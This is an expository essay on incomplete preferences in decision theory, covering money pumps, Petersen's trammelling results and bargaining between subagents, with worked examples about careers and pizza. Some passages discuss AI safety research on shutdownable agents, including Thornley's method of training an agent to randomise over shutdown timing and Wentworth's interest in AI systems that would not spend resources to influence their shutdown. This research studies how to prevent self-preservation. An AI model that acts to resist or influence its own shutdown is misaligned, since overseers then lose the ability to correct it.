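Thornley concludes that the designer must expect some money pumps more often than others. If the first pump has probability 0.6 and the second 0.4, the chance of a dominated result is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p. Always choosing B lowers this to its minimum of 0.4. To do better, the designer would have to give the agent foresight, which would let it avoid dominated results while keeping its preferential gaps. Another commenter found it odd to imagine an agent that has been heavily optimised against dominated policies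 but still can't look ahead.

Reducing the chance of a dominated result can also make the results worse overall. Thornley shows this with an agent that has complete preferences. It ranks A+ above A and A above A−, and must choose between A and A−. Choosing A− leads to A+ with probability 0.6 and is a mistake with probability 0.4. Always choosing A− minimises the chance of a dominated result. But suppose A+ pays one dollar more than A, A− pays ten dollars less than A, and the mistake leaves the agent with A−. Then always choosing A− loses 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.40 dollars on average compared with always choosing A. Since a designer's commitments matter here even though the agent's preferences have no gaps, Thornley suspects that Wentworth and Lorell's result is mainly about the value of commitments for short-sighted agents.

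### Better results with the same chance of domination

The chance of a dominated result doesn't measure how good the results are, so the calculation below evaluates the careers themselves. It is not from the exchange between Thornley and Wentworth. It again uses the two equally likely pumps, with scores from the exchange-rate model, in which B+ scores 4.6 at the money-leaning end and 6.4 at the love-leaning end.

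Suppose the agent tosses a coin whenever it has a gap. In the first pump, it ends with A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and A+ a quarter of the time. In the second, it ends with B half the time, A a quarter of the time, and B+ a quarter of the time. The designer could instead give it one of two complete rankings, or toss a coin once to choose between them.

| How the agent chooses | A | B | A+ | B+ | Money-leaning score | Love-leaning score |
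|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss at every gap | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 5.15 | 5.1 |
| Ranking B+, A+, B, A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Ranking A+, B+, A, B | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Coin toss between the two rankings | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5.3 | 5.2 |

Compared with tossing a coin at every gap, the last row moves a probability of 1/8 from A to A+ and another 1/8 from B to B+. Both changes are improvements by the agent's original preferences, and we don't need to compare accounting with music to know that. The chance of a dominated result is still one half. Thornley's arithmetic is correct, but the designer can still gain.

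The gain comes from the second choice. An agent that tosses a coin at every gap misses half of the upgrades it is offered. Ending with B instead of A+ in the first pump isn't dominated, and neither is ending with A instead of B+ in the second, because the agent has a gap between the two options in each case. But over both pumps, the agent gives up A+ for B about as often as it gives up B+ for A, so it ends up with fewer of the better-paid careers.

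If the agent already takes every upgrade it is offered, the designer gains nothing by ranking A above B or B above A. The agent can toss a coin between A and B at the start and still end up with each of the four careers a quarter of the time.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. By this definition, an agent that always takes A+ over B and B+ over A has filled the gaps in both pairs. Its random choice between A and B now looks like indifference, since a small raise for either career would settle it. So the designer's improvement removes gaps if the agent treats the second choice like any other choice between the same careers. But an agent that remembers it has just made a first choice could accept the offer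 that follows without generally preferring A+ to B.

The designer must also choose the ranking carefully. In the exchange-rate model, a weight of 0.51 on love gives the first ranking in the table and a weight of 0.49 gives the second. A weight of 0.6 also keeps all of the agent's strict preferences but ranks B above A+, so the agent would end with B in both pumps. That outcome scores 4 and 6, which is worse at the money-leaning end than tossing a coin at every gap, so an agent with the original preferences wouldn't prefer that completion to keeping its gaps.

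### Starting with different careers

Thornley's calculation assumes that the agent chooses A with the same probability in both pumps. This is reasonable if the agent sees only a choice between two careers. But under the veto rule, an agent with a gap keeps whatever it already has, so its choice depends on which career it starts with.

Suppose the agent starts with A in the first pump and B in the second, and must give up its current career to receive the later offer. Under the veto rule, it refuses the first swap in both pumps and always gets a dominated result. Either ranking in the table lowers the chance of a dominated result to one half. With the first ranking, for example, the agent moves from A to A+ in the first pump and keeps B in the second, so the designer's only change is to replace A with A+.

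A third completion does better still. It gives love a weight of exactly 0.5, so A and B are tied, and so are A+ and B+. If the designer also makes the agent accept swaps between tied careers, the agent will always end with A+ or B+, with expected scores of 5.6 and 5.4, and never get a dominated result. The agent is still short-sighted, but its current career is now a clue to which swap is worth making. This wouldn't work if only agents that kept their first career got the upgrade.

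The argument for filling preference gaps is therefore stronger against an agent that sticks with what it has than against one that chooses at random. Thornley assumes random choice partly because some sets of options have no obvious status quo.

### Would optimisation fill the gaps?

A designer who has done these calculations may want to fill the gaps in an agent's preferences, but it is less clear that real processes would push AI systems toward complete preferences. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, considers three sources of pressure: developers work to make systems more capable, less capable systems drop out of use, and developers may use AI systems to improve their successors. If vulnerability to money pumps makes a system less competent, all three should reduce that vulnerability.

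Bales doubts that a system's vulnerability to money pumps would be eliminated, because eliminating it has limited benefits. A system loses nothing from a money pump it never encounters, and someone who wanted to exploit the system could use fraud or threats instead. Firms face strong competition, yet many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce a cycle. For example, Alice and Bob may outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol may outvote Alice to choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice may outvote Bob to choose Z over X. Boards presumably keep voting this way because the cycles rarely do much harm or because majority voting has other advantages.

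Making preferences satisfy the axioms also takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as understanding the stock market better. Exact expected utility maximisation also requires too much computation when a system represents the world in fine detail. Bales therefore expects optimisation to bring systems closer to expected utility maximisation, mainly in the situations they are most likely to meet. He suspects that the money pump argument for completeness works for predicting how advanced AI will behave, though he doesn't defend this in the paper.

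Training can also complete an agent's preferences when no money pump is involved. Developers often train agents in Markov decision processes, where every action in every state earns a numerical reward and the agent always knows which state it is in. Thornley notes that these problems always have an optimal policy that involves no randomness. An agent trained until it performs optimally may therefore always choose the same action in a given state, which gives it complete preferences by his behavioural definition.

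Language models provide another example. Developers commonly show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that this method doesn't let people say that two answers are incomparable. Someone forced to choose between such answers may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a system learning from these choices will model the person as imperfectly rational, although the inconsistency comes from being forced to choose.

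In both cases, the gaps disappear because the reward puts every result on one scale. In Wentworth and Lorell's argument, by contrast, the designer judges each change by the agent's original preferences and fills a gap only if every subagent gains. A reward function may rank music above accounting for reasons that the original agent wouldn't accept.

Training can also create gaps in an agent's preferences. If an agent can't tell which state it is in, the best policy may require choosing at random. *The shutdown problem* uses this to train an agent to choose at random between being shut down earlier or later. Its method reduces the agent's reward for repeating a choice and erases its memory between attempts. Thornley also replies more generally to Wentworth and Lorell that a designer who can fill gaps can decide to leave them in.

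### Who accepts the precommitment

John and David both have to agree to the pizza contract, but the designer accepts the precommitment on the agent's behalf without asking it. The agent may never know that it could have had different preferences.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley distinguishes two conclusions that people draw from money pumps. Outside AI safety, they usually conclude that rationality requires agents to satisfy axioms such as completeness. Within AI safety, they conclude that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy them. In Thornley's view, the traditional argument for the second conclusion is that such agents will recognise that they must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated policies. Wentworth and Lorell's result doesn't support that argument, because the designer recognises the problem, not the agent. The agent benefits from the change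 only because it lacks an ability we would expect an advanced agent to have.

Bales makes a similar distinction. Early writing often assumed that AI systems would rewrite themselves to avoid exploitation. He finds it unclear whether they would, so he considers pressure from developers and selection instead. That pressure could still produce systems with complete preferences, but expecting that outcome would be a prediction about how people build and select AI systems, and it could fail if those people wanted something else.

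In one version of the case, the agent itself does accept complete preferences. Suppose someone can think ahead now but won't be able to later, because she is about to go travelling and will leave a recruiter to answer job offers one at a time. The recruiter will toss a coin whenever she has no preference. If she expects the two pumps with equal probability, she will prefer to leave the recruiter either ranking from the table, and would pay a small fee to do so. But she could get the same expected scores by telling the recruiter to toss a coin at the first choice and accept any offer that follows, and her own preferences could then stay incomplete.

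## Options the agent did not foresee: whether repeated choices complete its preferences

An agent that doesn't precommit, and whose designer leaves its preferences alone, might still end up acting on complete preferences because of its earlier choices. Suppose an agent is offered a choice between A+, a well-paid accounting job, and B, a career as a musician. It has a preferential gap between them and picks B. Someone then unexpectedly offers to swap B for A, the same accounting job at a lower salary. The agent has no preference between A and B, so it could have taken either if this had been its first choice. Now it must keep B, because taking A would leave it worse off than if it had accepted A+.

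In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen calls this effect, in which earlier choices shrink the set of options the agent is permitted to choose, trammelling. He raises it as a possible objection to Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), his rule for choosing plans. If every choice shrank the set a little, an agent following DSM might gradually come to behave like a utility maximiser without having agreed to become one.

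In the example, the agent hasn't completed its preferences. If someone offers it A+ again, it may accept or refuse. An agent that ranked B above A+ would have to refuse, and one that ranked B between A+ and A would have to accept. The trammelled agent behaves more like someone who has set a minimum salary for accounting jobs but is still undecided about accounting.

### What the agent knew when it first chose

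Petersen distinguishes three states of knowledge. An agent may know its whole decision tree, meaning every choice and chance event it could meet. It may be uncertain about the tree but have a probability for each possibility. Or it may be unaware of some continuation and so assign no probability to it. For unaware agents, he also asks whether the unforeseen part of the tree contains new options or only ones the agent was already considering.

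| Decision tree | Without chance events | With chance events |
|---|---|---|
| Known | No trammelling | No trammelling |
| Uncertain | Same as a known tree with chance events | Same as a known tree with chance events |
| Partly unforeseen, same options | No trammelling | Not examined |
| Partly unforeseen, new options | Limited trammelling | Not examined |

The first row rests on a conceptual argument by Petersen and Eric Chen, while the results for unforeseen trees rest on proofs. In the argument's example, the agent knows from the start that it can either take A+ or go on to a choice between A and B. It goes on, and must then choose B. An observer sees it turn down A for B, just as in the opening case. But A+ was available when the agent made its plan, so A was never permissible, and the agent was free to choose only between A+ and B.

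Petersen treats a chance event before the choice between A and B in the same way. The exchange-rate model adds a complication here, which is not from his article. Suppose the agent can take A+, or take B and later receive an offer of A with probability p. Taking B and then accepting A if it comes has a money-leaning score of 4 + 2p and a love-leaning score of 6 − 2p. A+ scores 6.6 and 4.4, so it beats this plan on both only if p is above 0.8. If p is one half, the agent may therefore accept A when the offer arrives. (If it can randomise at the start, it will reject this plan, which scores 5 on both, because a coin toss between A+ and B scores 5.3 and 5.2.)

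Petersen's extended rule, Global-DSM, requires the agent to refuse A if it never foresaw the offer. The rule attaches the unforeseen choice to the original decision tree, as if it had been certain to come, and forbids the agent to settle on anything worse than an option it knew it could have had. An agent can therefore have less freedom after a surprise than after an event it thought had an even chance of happening.

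### Familiar options and new ones

According to Petersen's Proposition 7, a surprise that brings no new options causes no trammelling. Suppose the agent has chosen career B over career A+ and then learns that it can swap back. Both careers were acceptable at the start and remain so, because losing options never makes a remaining one unacceptable.

New options can cause a different problem if the agent's preferences are not transitive. Suppose it prefers a job at firm X to one at firm Y, and the job at Y to one at firm Z, but has no preference between X and Z. Given a choice between X and Z, it may take Z. If someone then unexpectedly offers it Y, it will end up with a job worse than one it could have had, whether it keeps Z, which is worse than Y, or switches to Y, which is worse than the job at X that it turned down. With transitive preferences, it would have chosen X over Z. Petersen therefore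 assumes transitivity in his results about new options.

Transitive preferences don't prevent all regret. An agent with a preferential gap between A and B might choose A, then discover that B would have led to A+, which it prefers to A. Petersen points out that an agent indifferent between A and B could make the same mistake, so the cause is ignorance rather than the gap. A precommitment would not help, since an agent that can't foresee such surprises can't tell which completion would prevent the mistake.

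Proposition 8 states when an agent remains free to choose among its options no matter how its decision tree grows. The agent must have a preferential gap between every two options it faces, and it must not prefer any other option to any of them. The opening case fails the second condition because the agent prefers A+ to A. This condition is stricter than necessary because it covers every option the agent has preferences over. In practice, A+ doesn't stop the agent from choosing A unless the agent has had a chance to take A+.

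### Two professions with three salaries each

To find out how much freedom the agent keeps in the long run, Petersen sorts its options into comparability classes. The agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two options from different classes. Proposition 9 shows that the agent will always be free to choose the best option from any class, so it keeps at least as many options as there are classes.

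As an example with two classes, let A1, A2 and A3 be accounting jobs and B1, B2 and B3 be musical careers, each class in rising order of pay. In the exchange-rate model, the accounting jobs score 0 for love and 10, 11 and 12 for money, and the musical careers score 10 for love and 0, 1 and 2 for money. Every accounting job then has a higher money-leaning score and a lower love-leaning score than every musical career, so the agent has a gap in all nine pairs of one accounting job and one musical career.

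In the sequence below, the agent expects each choice to be its last. The final column counts the pairs in which it would still be free to choose either option.

| Step | Choice | What the agent may take | What it takes | Pairs still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A2 or B1 | Either | B1 | 6 |
| 2 | Keep B1 or take A1 | Only B1 | B1 | 6 |
| 3 | Keep B1 or take A3 | Either | B1 | 3 |
| 4 | Keep B1 or take A2 | Only B1 | B1 | 3 |
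| 5 | Keep B1 or take B3 | Only B3 | B3 | 1 |
| 6 | Keep B3 or take A3 | Either | A3 | 1 |

The agent is trammelled at steps 2 and 4. At step 4, it must refuse A2, which it could have chosen at step 1, because it has since turned down A3. By step 5, it is free to choose either option in only one of the nine pairs. It can't lose that last freedom, because no accounting job is better than A3 and no musical career is better than B3. A corollary of Proposition 9 is that whenever the best options from several classes are available together, the agent may choose any of them.

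Petersen (2024) describes his result as a limit on how far complete preferences could account for the agent's behaviour, in the abstract of a talk at Oxford. The limit is loose, because with a hundred salaries in each profession, the proposition would guarantee free choice in only one of the 10,000 pairs with gaps. But the agent loses its freedom only over jobs that are worse than something it has already had the chance to take, so the loss may matter little to it.

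The result also requires comparability to be transitive, meaning that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can also compare X with Z. The careers above meet this condition only because the raises are small. An accounting job that scored 16 for money would have a money-leaning score of 9.6 and a love-leaning score of 6.4, compared with 4 and 6 for B1. The agent could compare this job with both A1 and B1 but could not compare A1 with B1, so the jobs would no longer divide into classes. Petersen's illustration avoids this by assuming that options in different categories are never comparable, however good one becomes. Proposition 8 doesn't require classes and would still protect choices between jobs that no other job beats.

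Petersen leaves out unforeseen trees that contain chance events. He suspects they would not change his main conclusions. The example with the 0.8 threshold gives some reason for caution, however, because a probability determined whether the agent could accept A. He also doesn't offer a full theory of choice for unaware agents, and says the literature lacks one even for agents with complete preferences.

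### Whether the agent completes its preferences at the start

John Wentworth objected in the comments that Petersen had defined trammelling in a way that misses the problem. As he understands DSM, the agent somehow picks one of the permissible plans at the first moment, then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit this plan. In his view, this just moves all the trammelling to the start. Wentworth doesn't think it matters that nobody can predict which plan the agent will pick. The same is true of an agent whose preferences gradually become complete in an unpredictable direction, which is what people worried about trammelling have in mind.

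Petersen uses Bradley's distinction between the choices that an agent's preferences permit, the ones they require and the ones the agent actually makes. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up. But it chose its direction arbitrarily, so walking towards the hay doesn't mean that it prefers hay.

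The mule's behaviour also depends on whether it prefers the hay or only plans to reach it. The distinction therefore matters even if Wentworth accepts all this and replies that he cares about what the mule does, whatever its preferences permitted. Suppose someone unexpectedly carries the mule to the water and will take it back only if it gives up a mouthful of hay. A mule that preferred hay strongly enough would accept. Under Global-DSM, this mule, which only had a plan to reach the hay, must refuse, because hay minus a mouthful is worse than the hay it could have had, while water is not.

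The two then turned to revealed preferences, those an observer would infer from an agent's choices. Wentworth noted that DSM takes one set of preferences as input and might produce behaviour that reveals another. He wanted to know whether the revealed preferences would be incomplete, because he was interested in AI systems that would not spend resources to influence whether someone shut them down. Lederman mentions a similar contrast in economics, where it is natural to think of psychological preferences, but not revealed ones, as incomplete.

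### One sequence of choices or several menus

Petersen replied that a single choice reveals very little, since an agent that takes B from a menu of A, A+ and B might take A+ next time. He therefore asked which preferences would predict the agent's choices from more than one menu.

| Menu | Prediction if there is a gap between the professions | Prediction if A+ and B are tied |
|---|---|---|
| A, A+, B | A+ or B | A+ or B |
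| A+, B, B+ | A+ or B+ | B+ |

A complete ranking allows both choices from the first menu only if it ranks A+ and B equally, and it then rules out taking A+ from the second. So no single complete ranking allows every choice the agent might make from the two menus.

Two observed choices can be enough to show this. If the agent takes B from the first menu and A+ from the second, a complete ranking would have to place B at least as high as A+, and A+ at least as high as B+, which contradicts the agent's preference for B+ over B. If the agent tosses a coin whenever it has a preference gap, it will make this pair of choices one time in four. Over five separate tries with each menu, it has a 94% chance of taking B from the first and A+ from the second at least once each.

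The six-step sequence also contains such a conflict. The agent kept B1 when it could have had A3, but later gave up B3 for A3, although it prefers B3 to B1. Because it expected each choice to be its last, we can't explain the earlier choice as a step in a plan to reach A3.

However, the test can fail if the agent has planned for both menus together. This argument is not from the exchange. Suppose the agent knows that a coin toss will decide which of the two menus it gets. Taking B from the first and A+ from the second has expected scores of 5.3 and 5.2. Taking A+ from the first and B+ from the second has expected scores of 5.6 and 5.4, so DSM rules out the first plan, which would have revealed the gap. DSM allows three plans, each of which fits a complete ranking: A+ from both menus, A+ from the first and B+ from the second, or B from the first and B+ from the second.

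Wentworth's description is therefore accurate for this agent once it has chosen a plan. One complete ranking could explain its responses to both menus under that plan. But if the agent faced the same problem again after a restart, it might choose another of the three plans, and the old ranking would give the wrong prediction.

One of Petersen's examples has the same pattern without any chance events. The agent chooses between careers A and B+, then between A+ and B, and ends up with two careers. If their order doesn't matter, it may end up with any of the four pairs except A and B, because it could have had A+ and B+ instead. A complete ranking could explain any one of the three remaining pairs, but none permits all three. An observer could therefore learn whether the agent's preferences were complete from many runs, but not from one.

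Such tests are easier for someone who can choose the menus. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025) consider an observer who can't. For that observer, checking whether choices fit incomplete preferences is computationally hard, and much harder than checking whether they fit complete ones. The menu test also assumes that the agent is consistent in other ways. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact rationality conditions under which slightly changing an option reveals incompleteness.

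*Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, a dissertation in economics, proposes a test that doesn't require comparing several menus. The test counts a person as undecided between two options if they would strictly prefer to postpone the choice. This makes sense for people who expect to learn more about what they want. But if no amount of further thought would fill the gaps in an agent's preferences, the agent would have no reason to postpone the choice, and the test would wrongly classify its preferences as complete.

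## Bargains that fail with nothing hidden: demands, forecasts and a lifeboat

A single agent that looks ahead can manage without a contract, but John and David need one and might fail to agree on it. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell make an exception for such a bargaining breakdown, but they do not discuss how common breakdowns are or what causes them. Even people who know each other's utilities and forecasts can end up with no contract, or with one that nobody keeps.

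### The contracts both would sign

In the pizza example with two offers, John and David both gain if his promise to accept anchovy is certain and David's promise to accept pepperoni takes effect with a probability, r, between 0.375 and 0.75. Compared with the veto rule, John gains r − 0.375 and David gains 0.375 − 0.5r. (The post gives no such figures. These and the later numbers about John and David are illustrations.)

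| r | John's gain | David's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.09375 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 |

Within this range, whatever helps John hurts David. Economists long doubted that theory could predict where in such a range two people would settle. Tyson (2004), in *Iterative Dominance and Sequential Bargaining*, quotes Ludwig von Mises's view that theory determines the terms of an occasional act of barter only "within broad margins".

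Later theorists proposed rules for picking a point. One rule gives both people the same gain, so r = 0.5. It is a special case of Ehud Kalai's proportional solution, which fixes the ratio between the gains. Nash's solution maximises the product of the gains, so r = 0.5625. Doubling all of David's utilities wouldn't affect Nash's solution, but it would move the equal-gain contract from 0.5 to 0.5625.

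David can therefore defend 0.5 as fair and John can defend 0.5625. Each would rather sign on the other's terms than not sign, so the disagreement is harmless unless both refuse to concede. A single agent with these two utility functions wouldn't have this problem, because it has a preferential gap between any two values of r in the range and can pick either.

### Demands that leave no contract

In Nash's demand game, both people state their terms at the same time and can't revise them. Suppose John names the lowest r he will accept and David names the highest. If John's number is no higher than David's, they sign a contract at the midpoint. Otherwise, there is no contract.

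Every r in the range is an equilibrium of this game, meaning that neither person can do better by changing only his own demand. If David will accept at most 0.6, John does best by demanding exactly 0.6, and if John demands 0.6, David does best by setting his limit there. But failure is also an equilibrium if, say, John demands 0.75 and David will accept at most 0.375. Neither can gain by giving way alone, because the other's terms would leave him no better off than the veto rule.

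A deadline doesn't solve the problem. Tyson studies bargainers who lose by waiting and who can all make offers at any time. He can predict a unique result only by ruling out cases in which, at the deadline, people with opposed preferences would each prefer either option to no deal. John and David are in that position for any two values of r inside the range.

#### Paying to back down

Real negotiators can usually retreat from a demand, but they may face a penalty for it. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, gives the example of a union leader who may lose her job if she accepts less than she announced. Such a penalty can help her, because if she would rather have no deal than back down, a manager who faces no penalty has to concede.

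In Dutta's model, two people make demands. If the demands are incompatible, each person then chooses to stick to their own or accept the other's terms. If both stick, there is no deal. Anyone who accepts less than they demanded incurs a penalty that rises with the concession, and both people know these penalties from the start.

Suppose that John or David incurs a penalty for backing down equal to the utility he concedes. If John demands r = 0.7, David can reply with 0.5625.

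- If David backed down, he would gain 0.025 from the contract but pay a penalty of 0.06875. He would rather have no contract, so he sticks to his demand.
- If John backs down, he gains 0.1875 and pays 0.1375. He would rather do that than have no contract, so he concedes.

John demanded so much that David had no reason to concede. According to Dutta's result for penalties of this kind, if neither person randomises, they always agree on an r between 0.5 and 0.625. As the penalties grow, this range narrows to a single value, which is 0.5625 if each person's penalty stays in proportion to the utility he concedes, and 0.5 if both people incur the same penalty for the same change in r. In general, this limit is Kalai's solution, with the ratio of gains set by the ratio of the penalties.

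Known costs of backing down therefore don't have to cause a breakdown. Dutta adapted his model from Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, in which people make demands before they know how costly it will be to back down. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reports Crawford's finding that people may then fail to agree. When high costs are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of failure. Crawford's bargainers learn only their own costs, so his model does involve private information.

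#### Commitments that may not hold

Bargaining can also fail without private information if people are unsure whether their commitments will hold. Suppose that before John and David meet, each can try to bind himself to terms that give him nearly the whole gain, which means an r just below 0.75 for John and just above 0.375 for David. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8. If only one person is bound, the other accepts his terms. If neither is bound, they settle on 0.5625, and if both are bound, they sign nothing. John's expected gains are as follows.

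| John | David tries to bind himself | David does not try |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to bind himself | 0.0675 | 0.3375 |
| Does not try | 0.0375 | 0.1875 |

John does better by trying, whatever David does. David's gains are half of John's in the matching cases, so David does better by trying too. They therefore both try, and 64% of the time they end up without a contract. On average, each gains 36% of what he would have gained if neither had tried.

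As long as John makes his extreme demand, a more modest demand doesn't help David. If John's attempt succeeds, David gets almost nothing whatever he demanded. If it fails, David does best with the largest demand he can make.

Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020) has a milder version of this trade-off. Two people each choose how tough to be, and greater toughness always brings a risk of breakdown. In the only equilibrium, they split the gain evenly, unless one is more risk-averse and so gets less.

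Adding people can make agreement harder. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* examines groups whose members can declare, before each vote, that they will reject any proposal giving them less than some threshold. Each declaration binds with a fixed probability. If the vote must be unanimous, there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the gain. Efficient equilibria also exist, but only if declarations are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. Under any majority rule short of unanimity, every equilibrium is efficient.

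The veto rule is a unanimity rule, so this result is a problem for a system with many subagents. Such a system couldn't simply switch to majority voting, because a majority could impose a contract that leaves another subagent worse off. That contract might not be an improvement by the system's original preferences, which count only unanimous gains.

### Different forecasts

So far, John and David have agreed about which offers to expect. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that if the parties have different beliefs, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive.

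Suppose each offer is either pepperoni or anchovy. John expects pepperoni with probability 0.2, David still expects it with probability 0.5, and each knows the other's forecast. By John's forecast, the veto rule is worth 1.68 to him. The contract is worth 1.2 to him if only his own promise takes effect and 1.72 if both do, so its expected value is 1.2 + 0.52r. He will sign only if r is at least 0.923, but David will sign only if r is at most 0.75, so no value of r suits both.

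They could try other lotteries, such as one that sometimes puts only David's promise into effect. The table shows what each person expects to gain or lose, by his own forecast, compared with the veto rule.

| Promises in force | John's gain | David's gain |
|---|---|---|
| John's only | −0.48 | 0.375 |
| David's only | 0.36 | −0.375 |
| Both | 0.04 | −0.125 |

David will accept a lottery only if the probability of "John's only" is at least the probability of "David's only" plus a third of the probability of "both". But with those odds, John loses at least 0.12 times the combined probability of "David's only" and "both". If that combined probability is zero, the lottery can contain only John's promise, which he won't give without getting something in return. So no lottery over the two promises is acceptable to both David and John.

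The contract fails because each person thinks the offers that require his own sacrifice, anchovy for John and pepperoni for David, are more common than the other thinks they are. They could sign if they shared either forecast. If both expected pepperoni 20% of the time, any r between 0.923 and 1 would work, and if both expected it 50% of the time, any r between 0.375 and 0.75 would work. If they discussed their reasons and both settled on 35%, any r above about 0.545 would work.

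If John expects pepperoni 50% of the time and David expects it only 20% of the time, each thinks the other will give way more often. John will sign if r is above 0.375. David gains 0.72 − 0.26r, which is positive even if his promise is certain. The range of r that both accept therefore grows to between 0.375 and 1.

### Bets, insurance and shifting weights

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance may let people with different beliefs still agree to the contract. Their post doesn't work this out, but Critch and Russell had already analysed how bets form part of an efficient agreement in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017).

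In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If they in effect bet on the colour, with the robot giving the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

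A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum of their utilities couldn't do this. To give Alice the whole cake when it is red, it would have to put more than two thirds of the weight on her, and it would then also give her the whole cake when it is green. Critch and Russell prove that an efficient policy must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to what the robot has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, her weight becomes nine times his. Giving her the whole cake then scores 9 × 30 = 270, and splitting it scores 9 × 20 + 20 = 200. If people share the same beliefs, these probabilities are equal and the relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

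The proof treats the efficient robot as an ordinary expected utility maximiser that acts as if a weighted coin had decided between two possibilities. Either Alice is right about the world and the robot should serve her values, or Bob is right and it should serve his. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, notes that many people would call this a confusion of "is" and "ought". He speculates that a person who made decisions this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

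This qualifies Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion that a group with no dominated policy is a utility maximiser. If the members' forecasts differ, the group's ranking of cakes and pizzas may change with whatever it observes, even if nobody cares about the observation for its own sake.

#### Betting with pizza

John and David can sometimes use the same idea. Suppose John's forecast for pepperoni is 25% instead of 20%. No lottery over the two promises lets both gain, but the following conditional deal does.

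- If they start with anchovy, and the first offer is anchovy and the second is pepperoni, David accepts the pepperoni.
- If they start with mushroom and both offers are anchovy, John accepts the second offer with probability 0.6.
- In all other cases, they follow the veto rule.

By their own forecasts, David loses 0.125 from the first part and gains 0.15 from the second, while John gains 0.1875 from the first and loses about 0.169 from the second. Both therefore expect to come out slightly ahead. If the first offer is pepperoni, which David thought more likely than John did, David never gives up anchovy. Under Critch and Russell's rule, a pepperoni offer doubles David's weight relative to John's, and an anchovy offer cuts it by a third.

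This method stops working when John's forecast is 20%. With every change from the veto rule that helps David, John loses 0.32 for each 0.25 that David gains. For instance, if they start with mushroom and get two anchovy offers, switching to anchovy loses John 0.5 × 0.64 × 1 = 0.32 and gains David 0.5 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.25. In the other direction, John gains at most 0.32 for each 0.25 that David loses. So no exchange of pizzas, however they tie it to the offers, can leave both better off by their own forecasts. The veto rule is therefore undominated, although their preferences over toppings are as incomplete as before.

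#### Insurance with money

Money can solve the problem. Suppose each of them values a dollar at one unit of utility. Whenever they swap mushroom for anchovy, David pays John $1.50, and whenever they swap anchovy for pepperoni, John pays David $1.50. The person who is paid loses one unit from the new topping and gains 1.5 from the payment. The other gains two units from the topping and pays 1.5. Whatever offers arrive, neither ends up worse off than under the veto rule, so they don't need to agree on a forecast.

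The payments work like insurance, because each person is compensated exactly when he makes a sacrifice. They also remove the need to sign anything in advance, since both people can agree to each swap when it comes up. But the payments require something both people value and can hand over. One person with two utility functions has no way to transfer money between them, though he would normally have a single forecast and so wouldn't need to.

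Critch and Russell assume that the parties already know each other's beliefs and have finished updating on them. In his own paper, Critch points out that efficiency isn't enough for an agreement. A policy that serves Alice alone is efficient, but Bob will refuse it if he can do better on his own. Critch is interested in this partly because two countries might consider building a powerful AI system together. If they can't agree on what it should do, each may race to build its own.

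An attractive bet can still fail later, as when Bob sees a red cake and would much rather have half of it than honour the agreement. Critch and Russell say bets could make negotiations more successful as long as the parties are still willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled.

### One seat in the lifeboat

This problem is most serious when the loser can lose everything. In the comments under the post, the commenter who raised the case of John's imprisonment and David's death gave a second example. John and David are slowly dying on a desert island. A rescue boat may come, but it will save only one of them. The commenter thought that neither would agree to a contract that saved only the other. Bargaining would probably break down, and one might kill the other. The result would then be arbitrary rather than rationally agreed.

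The commenter was responding to another commenter's argument that a group still trades like a utility maximiser if the return trade is impossible. That argument holds for John and David after the boat has left, because nobody can then exchange John's rescue for David's. But while both are on the island, either could still take the seat. The commenter was right that we can't assume every trade has zero probability.

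The other commenter replied that the group's preferences aren't strongly incomplete here, because John and David just have incompatible goals. This is true if the only possible outcomes are John's rescue, David's rescue and no rescue, because a utility function can give the first two the same number and the third a lower one. But suppose John, if rescued, could also deliver a letter to David's family, and both men would like him to. Both prefer John's rescue with the letter to his rescue without it, but they disagree about how either compares with David's rescue. Those three outcomes form a strongly incomplete triple.

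#### A lottery for the seat

The original commenter considered only contracts that name the survivor, but John and David could also draw lots. Suppose survival is worth 1 to each man and death 0. If they can't agree, they will fight, and each will survive with probability 0.4. With the remaining probability of 0.2, the boat sinks and both die. A coin toss for the seat gives each a survival chance of 0.5, so both prefer it to fighting. Both would also prefer any other lottery that gives John the seat with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

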